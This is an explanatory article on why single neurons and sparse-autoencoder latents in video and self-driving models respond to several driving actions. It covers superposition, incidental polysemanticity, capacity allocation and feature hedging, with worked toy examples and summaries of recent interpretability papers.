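# Polysemantic neurons and superposition in video models: why one unit responds to several driving actions

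## What does it mean for one unit to respond to several driving actions?

A polysemantic neuron is a neuron in an artificial neural network that responds to several apparently unrelated things. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports that most neurons in language models behave this way. In a network that processes driving video, such a neuron might become active both when the car brakes for a red light and when it changes lane. An engineer who wants to know why the car braked therefore can't treat the neuron as a braking detector, and switching it off may disturb lane changes too.

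Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo this mixing. The features an autoencoder learns can also be mixed, but for different reasons. To tell these cases apart, we first need to know what a neuron in a video model is.

### From a driving clip to an activation vector

In *Fine-Grained Ego-Vehicle Action Recognition from Driving Video*, Bao, Zhao and Li (2026) feed clips from a car's front camera to V-JEPA 2, a video model originally trained without action labels. Each clip has 16 frames of 224 by 448 pixels at ten frames a second, which covers 1.6 seconds of driving. V-JEPA 2 is a transformer, a network that splits its input into small pieces and passes information between them. It divides the clip into 8 time steps of two frames (0.2 seconds) each, and divides the image into a grid of 14 by 28 patches. This makes 3,136 small blocks of video, and the first layer turns each block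 into a list of numbers called a token.

Every later layer updates every token. An attention step first brings in information from other tokens. A feedforward step, which consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them, then transforms each token separately. After a few layers, a token that began as a patch of asphalt can therefore carry information about brake lights elsewhere in the frame or about how far the lane markings have moved. An activation vector is the list of numbers at one token position after one layer. Its length depends on the model. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) studies VideoMAE-B, a video model that produces 8 × 196 tokens per clip with 768 numbers in each.

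A neuron is one coordinate of that vector, such as the 212th of its 768 numbers. Ferrando and colleagues use the word more narrowly, only for the values that come straight out of the nonlinear function in a feedforward step. They do so because this function acts on each coordinate separately, which encourages features to line up with the coordinates. Where there is no such function, one could rotate all the vectors, undo the rotation in the next weight matrix, and get exactly the same output, so there is less reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

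Driving planners, the networks that choose the car's path, produce their activation vectors differently. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a planner that takes one front-camera image, the car's past motion and the intended route. The query, a single token of 384 numbers formed from the past motion and the route, gathers information from the image tokens over four transformer blocks. This gives one vector per scene to examine instead of thousands. The planner then computes candidate paths from the query, scores them and selects the best. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, examine planners that combine camera input with velocity, acceleration and a driving command. They take one vector per candidate path, just before the planner scores that path.

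These planners are not strictly video models, because they receive images from only one or two time steps and get much of their information about motion as plain numbers. A neuron in the query of Gagvani and colleagues' planner could track past speed without camera input, whereas a neuron in V-JEPA 2 could do so only through changes between frames. Both kinds of model provide evidence on the same question, but a result from one may not hold in the other. There is little evidence for either kind. Dokme and Vishwanath present their work as the first systematic study of sparse autoencoders on video representations, and both planner papers, published within months of each other, also claim to be the first of their kind.

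### Features, and two ways to mix a neuron

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a red light ahead or leftward rotation of the car. Nobody has a definition that the whole field accepts. Most of the work on polysemanticity does share an assumption, though, the linear representation hypothesis: each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of those directions. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and a network with $n$ features,

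$$x \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input and $w_i$ is its direction. Neuron $j$ then has the value $f_1 w_{1j} + f_2 w_{2j} + \dots$, so it responds to every feature whose direction has a nonzero $j$-th entry. Only a direction that runs exactly along one axis leaves the other neurons alone.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, braking and changing lane, along the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both neurons respond to both features. Because the directions are at right angles, adding the two neurons' values and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ recovers the braking feature exactly, with no contribution from the lane change. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation of this kind to show that polysemantic neurons can be a by-product of the coordinate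 system. The layer has room for both features and loses no information, but an observer who inspects one neuron at a time sees a mixture because the neuron axes don't line up with the feature directions.

Superposition is a stronger claim. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of a Claude language model, defines it as a layer of $n$ dimensions linearly representing many more than $n$ features. More than $n$ directions cannot all be at right angles in $n$ dimensions, so some must overlap, and mixed neurons become unavoidable. For example, three features can be represented in a plane by directions 120 degrees apart. On a clip where only the lane-change feature is active, with strength 1, a measurement along the braking direction then gives −1/2 instead of 0. This leakage is usually called interference. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that also requires a single decoder to be able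 to recover every feature to within a stated error. Without that condition, features would count as stored even if their directions overlapped too much to be separated.

Experimenters can confirm superposition in toy networks because they choose the features themselves and can read the directions off the weights. In a trained driving model, nobody knows the features in advance, and researchers have to estimate the directions from activations. Gagvani and colleagues call superposition the likely reason for polysemantic neurons, and Motzkus and Bernhard also invoke it, but both papers take this explanation from earlier work and do not measure superposition in a planner. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves imply superposition, and cites 2024 work in which they arose even though the features did not outnumber the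 neurons. A planner neuron that responds to both braking and lane changes may therefore result from superposition or from something else.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the first. It has a dictionary of $m$ entries, called latents, usually many more than the $d$ neurons, and it must rebuild each vector from only a few of them. In the TopK version that Dokme and Vishwanath train on video tokens, the calculation is

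$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x-b)+c),\,k\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, z + b.$$

The encoder subtracts an offset $b$ from the activation vector, multiplies the result by an $m \times d$ matrix $W_e$ and adds a bias $c$, which gives one score per latent. The ReLU function replaces negative scores with zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The result is $z$, the list of latent activations. The decoder then multiplies each column of $W_d$ by its latent's activation and adds up the results. Those columns are directions in the original model's activation space, and researchers hope they match the feature directions $w_i$.

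Training adjusts the SAE to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}},$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a small extra term that revives latents which have stopped responding to anything. Braking, lanes and meaning appear nowhere in this formula. If a latent ends up standing for one recognisable thing, it does so because that was an economical way to rebuild the data.

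An older design has no TopK step. It computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x-b)+c)$ and adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the latent activations. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active, but the penalty also makes the surviving activations too small, an effect that Ferrando and colleagues describe under the name shrinkage. TopK avoids the penalty and fixes the number of active latents directly.

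Three numbers describe the resulting dictionary: its width $m$, its expansion factor $m/d$, and L0, the number of latents active on one input. In a TopK SAE, L0 equals $k$ unless fewer than $k$ scores are positive, while in the penalised version researchers have to measure it as an average. A larger L0 means weaker sparsity. Dokme and Vishwanath use 6,144 latents for vectors of 768 numbers, an expansion factor of 8, with $k = 64$, so about one latent in a hundred is active on any token. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) release SAEs with an expansion factor of 64, or 49,152 latents for the same vector length, in *Prisma*, a software toolkit for this kind of research on image and video models.

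A standard SAE processes each token as a separate example, with no record of its frame or its position in the image, while an action label belongs to a whole clip. To claim that a latent responds to left turns, a researcher first has to combine its values over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and two clips with different labels may activate the same latent because both show a roadside tree. Dokme and Vishwanath show this in clips of hands and objects, using DINOv2, an image model that they apply frame by frame. One latent responds to clips of holding, pushing, pouring and dropping, which have a flat surface in common.

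### A mixed neuron and a mixed latent are different problems

A neuron mixes features because of how the driving model was trained. The cause may be rotated directions, superposition, or something else that led two features to the same coordinate. Whether an SAE latent mixes features also depends on the SAE's dictionary. A dictionary with too few entries may merge two features that the model keeps apart, and a badly chosen $k$ can also produce latents that don't represent any single feature.

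An SAE with 3,000 latents, trained on the planner's 384-number query, might have one latent that is active for both braking and lane changes. A second SAE with 12,000 latents might put the two responses on separate latents. The 384 neurons would be the same in both cases, because SAE training leaves the driving model frozen. Dictionary width and sparsity can therefore explain why a latent is mixed, but not why a neuron is.

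In practice, some latents do stay mixed, at least in image models. Joseph and colleagues still found polysemantic latents in their TopK SAEs for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, at both $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, and they suspect that $k$ was too small. But a latent with several triggers may also accurately reflect the model, if the model has one direction for something the triggers share.

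The literature's terminology makes the two problems easy to confuse. Motzkus and Bernhard call the entries of their dictionary "SAE neurons", and Dokme and Vishwanath call theirs "features", which is also the word for what the entries are supposed to find. Calling an entry a "latent" avoids confusing it with either, and "unit" can refer to both neurons and latents when a statement applies to both.

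### What counts as one action

How many driving actions a unit responds to depends partly on which list of actions is used. The most detailed list for driving video comes from EgoManeuver, a benchmark that Bao and colleagues assembled from seven public datasets. It contains 86,624 segments, totaling 190.8 hours, from 26 countries. Each moving segment has a lateral label and a longitudinal one. The six longitudinal actions are defined by speed alone. For example, a segment counts as "Decelerating" if the mean speed in its last second is at least 10 km/h below the mean in its first, and as "Stationary" if the speed never reaches 0.3 m/s.

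The 16 lateral actions depend on the road as well as the car. They comprise straight and curved lane keeping, turns, U-turns, lane changes, merges, branches, nudges, left lane borrowing, pulling over and pulling out, most with left and right versions. A lane change leads into a neighbouring lane that continues, while a branch leads into a lane that diverges from the current path, such as an exit. A nudge is a swerve around an obstacle within the lane, while lane borrowing takes the car briefly into the next lane and back. The steering can feel much the same to the driver in a lane change and a branch, or in a nudge and lane borrowing.

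Bao and colleagues' classifier, built on V-JEPA 2, mislabels 34% of right branches as right lane changes and 44% of left lane borrowings as left nudges. These percentages are rough because the test set has only 32 right branches and 25 left lane borrowings, but similar actions were also hard to tell apart during labelling. An initial rule used a threshold of 1.5 metres of sideways movement to separate nudges from lane borrowings, and human reviewers who watched the test videos then had to relabel 14 nudges as lane borrowings.

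If a classifier confuses several actions, it is unsurprising for one unit to respond to all of them, though the errors are not direct evidence about any single neuron or latent. A unit that tracks rightward drift, for example, would be active on right lane changes, right branches and right merges, so counting its labels would make it look polysemantic. Under the coarser labels of ROAD-Waymo, one of the seven source datasets, the same unit would respond to a single action, "move right".

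Combinations across the two axes also need care. Cars slow down to turn, so the same few seconds of video can be labeled both "Decelerating" and "Left turn", and a unit active on both labels may be responding to only one of them. A unit could also respond to two quite different scenes and appear to have a single trigger, because EgoManeuver has no separate label for braking for a light. A car that slows for a red light and a car that slows for a pedestrian are both labeled "Decelerating".

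## Why would a network put unrelated actions on one neuron?

The usual answer is superposition, which hurts a network's performance very little when the features that share a neuron rarely occur together. The idea is older, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave what they regarded as the first unambiguous demonstration in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to understand completely. Those networks worked on invented data rather than video, so the driving examples below are only labels for the numbers.

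### A network that has to compress

Elhage and colleagues asked whether a network can squeeze a long list of numbers into a shorter one and then get the long list back. The long list, $x$, holds the strengths of $n$ features. (Earlier $x$ stood for the activation vector, which is $h$ here.) With probability $p$ a feature is active, and its strength is then a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise its strength is zero. A matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $n$ columns, where $d$ is smaller than $n$, compresses the list, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

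$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The dot product $W_j \cdot W_i$, which is one entry of $W^TW$, gives the amount of feature $i$ that leaks into the output for feature $j$. Training adjusts $W$ and the bias $b$ to minimise

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ counts. In a driving planner, a red light would presumably have a high importance and the colour of a parked car a low one.

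Without the ReLU, representing more than $d$ features never helps this network, so it keeps the $d$ most important ones and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same if every feature is always active, but it can store more when features are rarely active. In a run with five features and two dimensions, when every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important features directions at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was active 20% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with opposite directions within each pair. At 10%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

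The ReLU reduces interference between features because it sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose only feature $i$ is active. The output for feature $j$ should be zero, and before the ReLU it is $W_j \cdot W_i\,x_i + b_j$. If the two directions point away from each other, this number is negative and the ReLU corrects it to zero. If the directions overlap slightly, the product is a small positive number, which does no harm if a negative bias cancels it. So when features are rare enough that usually only one is active, the network can pack their directions closely and make errors only on the few inputs where two are active together.

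### Six actions on four neurons

A hand-built example shows how such packing affects a single neuron. Four neurons form six different pairs, so each of six driving actions can have its own pair. When an action occurs, it sets both of its neurons to 1. We read the action back by adding the values of its two neurons, subtracting 1, and applying the ReLU. This is the toy model with columns such as $(1,1,0,0)$ and a bias of −1 on every output.

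| Action | Neurons | Readout when the car only brakes | Readout when it brakes and turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a light | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Accelerating | 3, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Left turn | 1, 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Right turn | 2, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Left lane change | 1, 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Right lane change | 2, 3 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds to braking for a light, left turns and left lane changes. Each of the four neurons looks polysemantic when examined alone, but together they identify any single action without error. For example, braking for a light activates neurons 1 and 2. The readout for a left turn then receives 1 from neuron 1 and 0 from neuron 3, and the subtraction reduces the total to zero.

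The readouts make mistakes when two actions happen at once. A car that brakes into a left turn produces the values 2, 1, 1, 0, and two lane-change readouts come on by mistake. No other two actions produce these values, so a better readout could still identify the actions. But if the designer had assigned neurons 3 and 4 to left turns, braking into a left turn would set all four neurons to 1 and turn on all six readouts. Each of the three ways to split the neurons into two pairs gives these same values, so no readout could tell which two actions had occurred.

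Every action in this code must share a neuron with four of the others. The designer can choose only which action to place on the opposite pair, and the table matches braking with accelerating and left with right because those actions can't happen together. Any packed code has to give up some combinations, and giving up the ones that never occur does the least harm.

Elhage and colleagues found a code of this kind in a trained network. They gave the network five hidden neurons, added a ReLU to keep them from going negative, and trained it on ten features. When each feature was active at most 4% of the time, every feature used a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. When features were active at least half the time, all five neurons were monosemantic. In between, some neurons represented one feature and others represented several. These results come from the best of 1,000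 training runs at each setting, and typical runs were similar but not identical. The hidden ReLU also served no purpose in this task except to restrict the code.

They therefore had another network compute the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 neurons. All the neurons were monosemantic when features were active 30% of the time. A few were slightly mixed at 10%, and by 0.1% all of them were highly mixed. At intermediate settings, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature. If driving models have neurons like this, a researcher who watches only the top-scoring clips could mistake one for a pure braking detector and miss its weaker response to lane changes.

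### Why rarity pays

The benefit of sharing is easy to calculate when two equally important features have only one dimension available. Each feature is independently active with probability $p$, and its strength when active is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

One option is to store them with opposite signs, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$, and to read them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, the weaker one cancels part of the stronger one. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), has an example with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, which come back as 0.2 and 0. Each output is wrong by the strength of the weaker feature. The average square of the smaller of two such random numbers is 1/6, there are two outputs, and both features are active with probability $p^2$, so the expected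 loss is

$$2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{6} \cdot p^2 = \frac{p^2}{3}.$$

The alternative is to keep one feature perfectly and always output the average value of the other, $p/2$. The loss is then the variance of the neglected feature:

$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

Sharing a dimension produces less error than dropping a feature whenever $p$ is below 4/7. At $p = 0.05$, the error is about 0.0008 with sharing and 0.016 with dropping, or about 19 times as much. The advantage of sharing grows as features get rarer, because a dropped feature adds error every time it occurs, while a shared dimension adds error only when both features occur together, and the probability of that falls with the square of $p$.

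The value of $p$ below which sharing is better also depends on the features' relative importance. Suppose an error on the second feature counts only $I$ times as much as an error on the first, with $I$ below 1. The loss from sharing is then $(1+I)\,p^2/6$, and the loss from dropping the second feature is $I\,(p/3 - p^2/4)$, so sharing gives the lower loss only when $p$ is below $4I/(2+5I)$. For a feature one tenth as important as the other, the limit is 0.16, because above it the errors that sharing adds to the important feature outweigh the benefit of representing the minor one.

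Elhage and colleagues checked this case by training ten networks at each combination of rarity and relative importance. The extra feature was either left out, stored in superposition, or given the dimension to itself, and the outcome changed abruptly as rarity and importance varied.

The rarest action may not get a place at all. The calculation makes both features rare, but a feature much rarer than its competitors contributes little for the space it takes. In the pentagon arrangement, with features active 5% of the time, making one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others caused the network to drop it and rearrange the other four into two opposite pairs. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, a 2025 study of toy networks with 1,000 features, likewise found that more frequent features tend to be better represented, with most directions close to length 1 or length 0. If something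 similar holds for driving, a small planner may not represent U-turns at all, in which case they wouldn't share a neuron with other actions.

### Which actions should share

Driving actions are not independent, so for most pairs the probability $q$ that both features are active at once is not $p^2$. Storing the two features with opposite signs gives an expected squared error of $q/3$. This error is zero if they never occur together, however common each one is by itself.

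At the other extreme, the two features nearly always occur together, and opposite signs are about the worst choice because the features cancel almost every time. It is better to merge them by storing the sum $x_1 + x_2$ and outputting half of it for each feature, which gives a loss of $p/3 - q/4$. Merging beats opposite signs once $q$ exceeds $4p/7$, meaning that more than four in seven occurrences of one feature coincide with the other. These figures assume simple fixed weights with no bias. A trained network could improve on them but would still have to make the same choice.

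Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on features whose occurrences were linked. Features that never occurred together took opposite directions, while those that always occurred together took directions at right angles, which prevents interference, if there was room. Two dimensions did not have room for three pairs of features that always occurred together, so the members of each pair lay side by side. As the features became more frequent, the members of each pair began to merge. No pair had merged while features were active less than about 5% of the time, one had by 5 to 15%, and all three had by about 25%. A larger network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten features kept the features within each group at right angles, so only features from different groups overlapped.

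If a car slows down for most of its turns, these results suggest that a network with spare capacity should represent turning and braking in separate directions, because it often needs to represent both at once. A network with too little capacity might merge them into a single "slowing into a turn" direction. Braking for a red light and changing lane are better candidates for sharing a neuron, since a car seldom does both in the same second. So are EgoManeuver's lateral actions, such as a U-turn and a right branch, which are never labelled together. The toy results suggest that a network would store such features with opposite signs, where the architecture permits negative values. The neuron's activation would then rise for one action and fall for the other, and someone who looked only at its largest positive values would miss the second action.

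The arithmetic of sharing a neuron is the same whether or not two features are related in meaning. In a real model, though, it depends on whether the features are active in the same activation vector, and two actions in one 1.6-second clip may affect different tokens. Also, a neuron that simply tracks the car's rotation would respond to left and right turns with opposite signs.

Sparse autoencoders show the opposite pattern. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that latents become mixed when features are likely to occur together, whether or not they are positively correlated. One case is hedging, in which a dictionary that is too small merges features. A neuron and a latent from the same driving model could therefore both be polysemantic, but the actions mixed in one could be quite different from those mixed in the other.

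### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned the competition for space into an allocation problem. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

which is the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. It is 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair. The capacities of all features can add up to at most the number of dimensions. In the six-action code every action has a capacity of 1/2, for a total of 3 out of a possible 4.

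If a little extra capacity would reduce the loss more on braking than on lane changes, the network can improve by moving some capacity from lane changes to braking. At the optimum, all features with partial capacity must therefore have the same marginal benefit. The most important features, whose marginal benefit stays above this level even with a full dimension, each get a clean direction, while the least important, whose benefit is below it even at zero capacity, are not represented. The features in between get partial capacity and are mixed together.

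Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each additional bit of capacity were worth more than the last, it would be best to complete one feature before starting another. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features with too few neurons, so their model is about computation with shared neurons, where the basic toy model is about storage. The result depends on the kurtosis $k$ of the features, a measure of how much a quantity stays near its average with occasional large excursions. At $k \le 3$ no feature ever shares. Above that, a feature shares if its importance $v_i$ satisfies

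$$\frac{2}{k-1}\lambda < v_i < \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold set by the total budget.

To connect this with rarity, if a feature is active with probability $p$ and its strength when active is spread evenly between −1 and 1, its kurtosis is $1.8/p$, so sharing becomes possible when $p$ falls below 0.6. At $p = 0.5$, only features with at least 77% of the threshold importance share a neuron, and less important ones are not represented. At $p = 0.05$, features with as little as about 6% of the threshold importance can share. The 0.6 is close to the 4/7 found above, but it comes from a different task and network, so the agreement is only rough support.

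On this account, which actions share a neuron depends on which features help reduce the model's training loss. Representing a red light well matters a lot for a planner trained to choose paths. For V-JEPA 2's label-free objective, a red light may matter less than the large patches of road and sky around it. The two models could therefore mix different actions even with the same number of neurons and the same training clips.

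### Mixing with neurons to spare

Neurons can also become polysemantic without a shortage of dimensions. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity and shows it in networks with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron. Training starts from random weights, and by chance two features may both begin with a strong connection to the same neuron. Training then strengthens both connections. A penalty that favours sparse activations, or noise in the neurons, can keep both features on that neuron.

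Features can end up on the same neuron by chance, even when there are many more neurons than features. If each of 100 features were assigned at random to one of 384 neurons, about 13 pairs would share a neuron, while at least 284 neurons would stay empty. Training removes some of these overlaps, but Lecomte and colleagues proved that a constant fraction can survive, according to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey of research on language models.

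An overlap between two features can survive training if they never occur together, because sharing a neuron then need not increase the loss. If they often coincide, they interfere, and training should separate them. This makes incidental polysemanticity hard to distinguish from superposition by looking at what activates a neuron, because both should produce mixtures of actions that seldom coincide. Retraining the network from different random weights is more informative. Chance overlaps should mostly involve different features each time, whereas Elhage and colleagues found that correlations in the data strongly influence which features superposition groups together.

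In the toy models of superposition, a sparsity penalty on the hidden activations removes superposition but raises the loss. Lecomte and colleagues, however, count such a penalty among the causes of mixing. The two results are consistent if the penalty encourages each feature to use few neurons, which discourages spreading a feature over many neurons but does not stop two features from sharing one.

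*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) gives independent evidence that a network's starting values matter. Networks that started with negative biases and trained without a sparsity penalty became about as monosemantic as the best network trained with one, and reached a slightly lower loss. Only the starting values had changed, so the task can't have required the mixing seen in the ordinary networks.

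A large driving model could easily contain both kinds of mixing. A wider network should relieve superposition by removing the shortage of neurons, but it would only make chance overlaps less frequent.

### From toy networks to trained ones

For larger networks the evidence is indirect. Elhage and colleagues point to InceptionV1, an image classifier in which the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. Later layers represent more specific things, which occur less often, so the toy model predicts more packing there. In language models, by contrast, the survey mentioned above reports that early layers hold many features in superposition, while middle layers include dedicated neurons for high-level features. The theory can fit both patterns, given suitable assumptions about how rare the features are. This flexibility is a weakness, because nobody can measure how rare a feature is without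 first finding it.

Theoretical work since 2025 has mainly refined the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) treats all features as equally important and distinguishes three phases. In the first, the network represents no more features than it has dimensions, so it can keep them all at right angles. In the second, it represents more features than dimensions, so they must overlap, but it still leaves some out. In the third, it represents every feature. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* adds that weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, changes the degree of superposition. Two planners with the same architecture and data might differ in how mixed their neurons are just because their engineers chose different weight decay values.

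The matrix $W^TW$ lists the overlap of every pair of features but makes it hard to see how they are organised as a group, especially if one doesn't know how to order them. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the frame operator $F = WW^T$, which stays the same when the features are reordered. Each eigenspace of $F$ is a set of directions that $F$ stretches by the same factor, and two features can interfere only if both have a component in the same eigenspace.

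Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. $F$ stretches the plane by 3/2 and the axis by 2. Each hand sign gets 2/3 of a dimension and each side of the coin gets 1/2, the inverses of these factors. Ivanov and colleagues prove that in the toy model, once the network has used up its capacity, every feature must lie within a single eigenspace. The six-action code breaks this pattern, since half of each action's squared length lies along $(1,1,1,1)$ and half in the other three dimensions. It also uses only 3 of its 4 units of capacity. Three opposite pairs would store the six actions in three dimensions, but that requires negative values, which neurons can't have immediately after a ReLU.

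Ivanov and colleagues also argue that compression doesn't explain all overlap between features. Some features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, and they call this incidental interference (Lecomte and colleagues use "incidental" differently). Others share dimensions because they are related, as the days of the week are by their cyclic order. They call this structural interference, and splitting such features into separate directions loses something the model represents. Left turn, straight ahead and right turn might well be related in this way in a driving model.

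Superposition is still hard to measure in a trained network. The simplest measure from the toy models is the sum of the squared entries of $W$ divided by the number of neurons. This equals the number of features per neuron if every stored feature has length 1. For the six-action code, whose directions are longer, it gives 3 instead of the true 1.5. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses it as a baseline for a measure that is based on sparse autoencoders and doesn't require knowing $W$. Such a measure can be applied to activations from a real model, but the result may depend on the width and sparsity of the autoencoder's dictionary.

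Counting a neuron's triggers can also mislead. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a confound in language models. Inputs counted as different concepts may contain the same word in different senses, so a neuron that responds to the word appears to mix concepts. The same problem arises in video when two differently labelled clips share a roadside tree.

Shi and colleagues note that a list of labels for each neuron is not enough to determine how many features the network stores or the angles between them. Confirming superposition in the query of Gagvani and colleagues' planner would require recovering more than 384 features from the query's 384 numbers.

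## What happens when the dictionary has too few entries?

A sparse autoencoder with fewer latents than the model has features can't give every feature its own latent. It often blends features that occur together instead of representing the most useful ones cleanly and ignoring the rest. This is because representing two features roughly can produce less reconstruction error than representing one exactly. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this effect hedging.

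### One latent for two actions

Suppose a driving model represents turning and braking as two directions $t$ and $b$, at right angles and of length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when it is active. Turning is active in 10% of the activation vectors and braking in 6%. Both of these figures include the 4% in which the car does both. The SAE has a single latent. To keep the calculation short, it also has no biases and uses the same direction $u$, of length 1, for encoding and decoding (an SAE with "tied weights"):

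$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x), \qquad \hat{x} = z\,u.$$

The squared error on a vector $x$ is then $\lVert x \rVert^2 - z^2$, so training has to make the average of $z^2$ as large as possible. If $u = c\,t + s\,b$, with neither $c$ nor $s$ negative, the latent's activation is $c$ for turning alone, $s$ for braking alone, and $c+s$ for both. The average of $z^2$ is

$$0.06\,c^2 + 0.02\,s^2 + 0.04\,(c+s)^2 = 0.10\,c^2 + 0.06\,s^2 + 0.08\,cs.$$

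The last term comes from the vectors in which the car turns and brakes at once, and it is zero unless $u$ contains some of each feature. The best direction is 0.85 turning plus 0.53 braking.

| Situation | Share of vectors | Squared error, pure turning latent | Squared error, mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning only | 6% | 0 | 0.28 |
| Braking only | 2% | 1 | 0.72 |
| Both | 4% | 1 | 0.11 |
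| Average over all vectors | | 0.060 | 0.035 |

The mixed latent responds with 0.85 to a turn, 0.53 to braking and 1.38 to both, so it looks polysemantic. When the car only turns, the reconstruction also includes 0.45 of the braking feature, even though the car isn't braking. The mixed latent is worse on plain turns but reduces the average error by 41%.

For two features at right angles, with probabilities $p_t > p_b$ and probability $q$ of occurring together, the best direction lies at an angle $\theta$ from turning, where

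$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2q}{p_t - p_b}.$$

Features mix more when they occur together more often or when their frequencies are closer. Even independent features mix slightly in this SAE, which is consistent with the theory mentioned earlier. If turning and braking are independent, $q = 0.10 \times 0.06 = 0.006$, and the best direction is 0.99 turning plus 0.15 braking.

If turning and braking never coincide, $q$ is zero and the latent represents only turning. Braking is then lost instead of merged with turning, so someone searching the dictionary would find no latent for it.

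That result depends on the two directions being at right angles. Suppose the two actions never coincide but the model stores them only 60 degrees apart, perhaps because both directions partly represent slowing down. The best latent then responds 0.95 to turning and 0.75 to braking. Its average error is 0.036, compared with 0.045 for a latent that points exactly along turning. If the model stores them in opposite directions, as the toy networks in the previous section did with features that never coincided, the ReLU prevents one latent from responding to both.

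A small dictionary merges only actions that occur together or that the model represents in similar directions. Braking and turning are likely to be merged, because drivers often brake into a turn. A merge of braking for a red light with changing lanes is unlikely unless the model represents them in similar directions, so a latent that responds to both probably needs another explanation.

### Hedging in toy experiments

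Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs on a similar problem, with separate encoder and decoder weights, biases, and the sparsity penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. Their two features were random perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. Feature 1 was active 25% of the time, and they varied how often feature 2 occurred with and without it.

| Relationship | Feature 2 when feature 1 is active | Feature 2 when feature 1 is inactive | What the latent learned |
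|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Feature 1 only |
| Hierarchical | 20% | never | Feature 1, plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 at $\lambda = 0.001$, feature 1 only at $\lambda = 0.1$ |
| Anticorrelated | 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

The decoder bias explains most of this pattern. It adds the same vector to every reconstruction, and in the independent case it learned feature 2 with a strength of 0.2, which is that feature's average. The latent then needs to represent only how much the expected amount of feature 2 changes when feature 1 appears. If the latent detects feature 1 perfectly, the lowest squared error comes from adding

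$$P(\text{feature 2} \mid \text{feature 1}) - P(\text{feature 2} \mid \text{no feature 1})$$

of feature 2 to its direction. For the four rows this gives 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, which has the right sign each time. The trained latent in the hierarchical case had slightly more than 0.2, presumably because its encoder also picked up some of feature 2, which this rule ignores.

A bias therefore changes the earlier answer for the case when turning and braking never coincide. The rule gives $0 - 0.06/0.90 \approx -0.07$, so the turning latent would contain a little negative braking. It would still respond only to turns, but an engineer who increased its activation by hand would also push the model slightly away from braking.

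A stronger sparsity penalty helped only when the features were positively correlated. In that case, the added component makes the latent active on some inputs that contain feature 2 alone, and the penalty discourages this extra activity. There is no extra activity to discourage in the hierarchical case, because feature 2 never occurs alone, or in the anticorrelated case, because the added component is negative.

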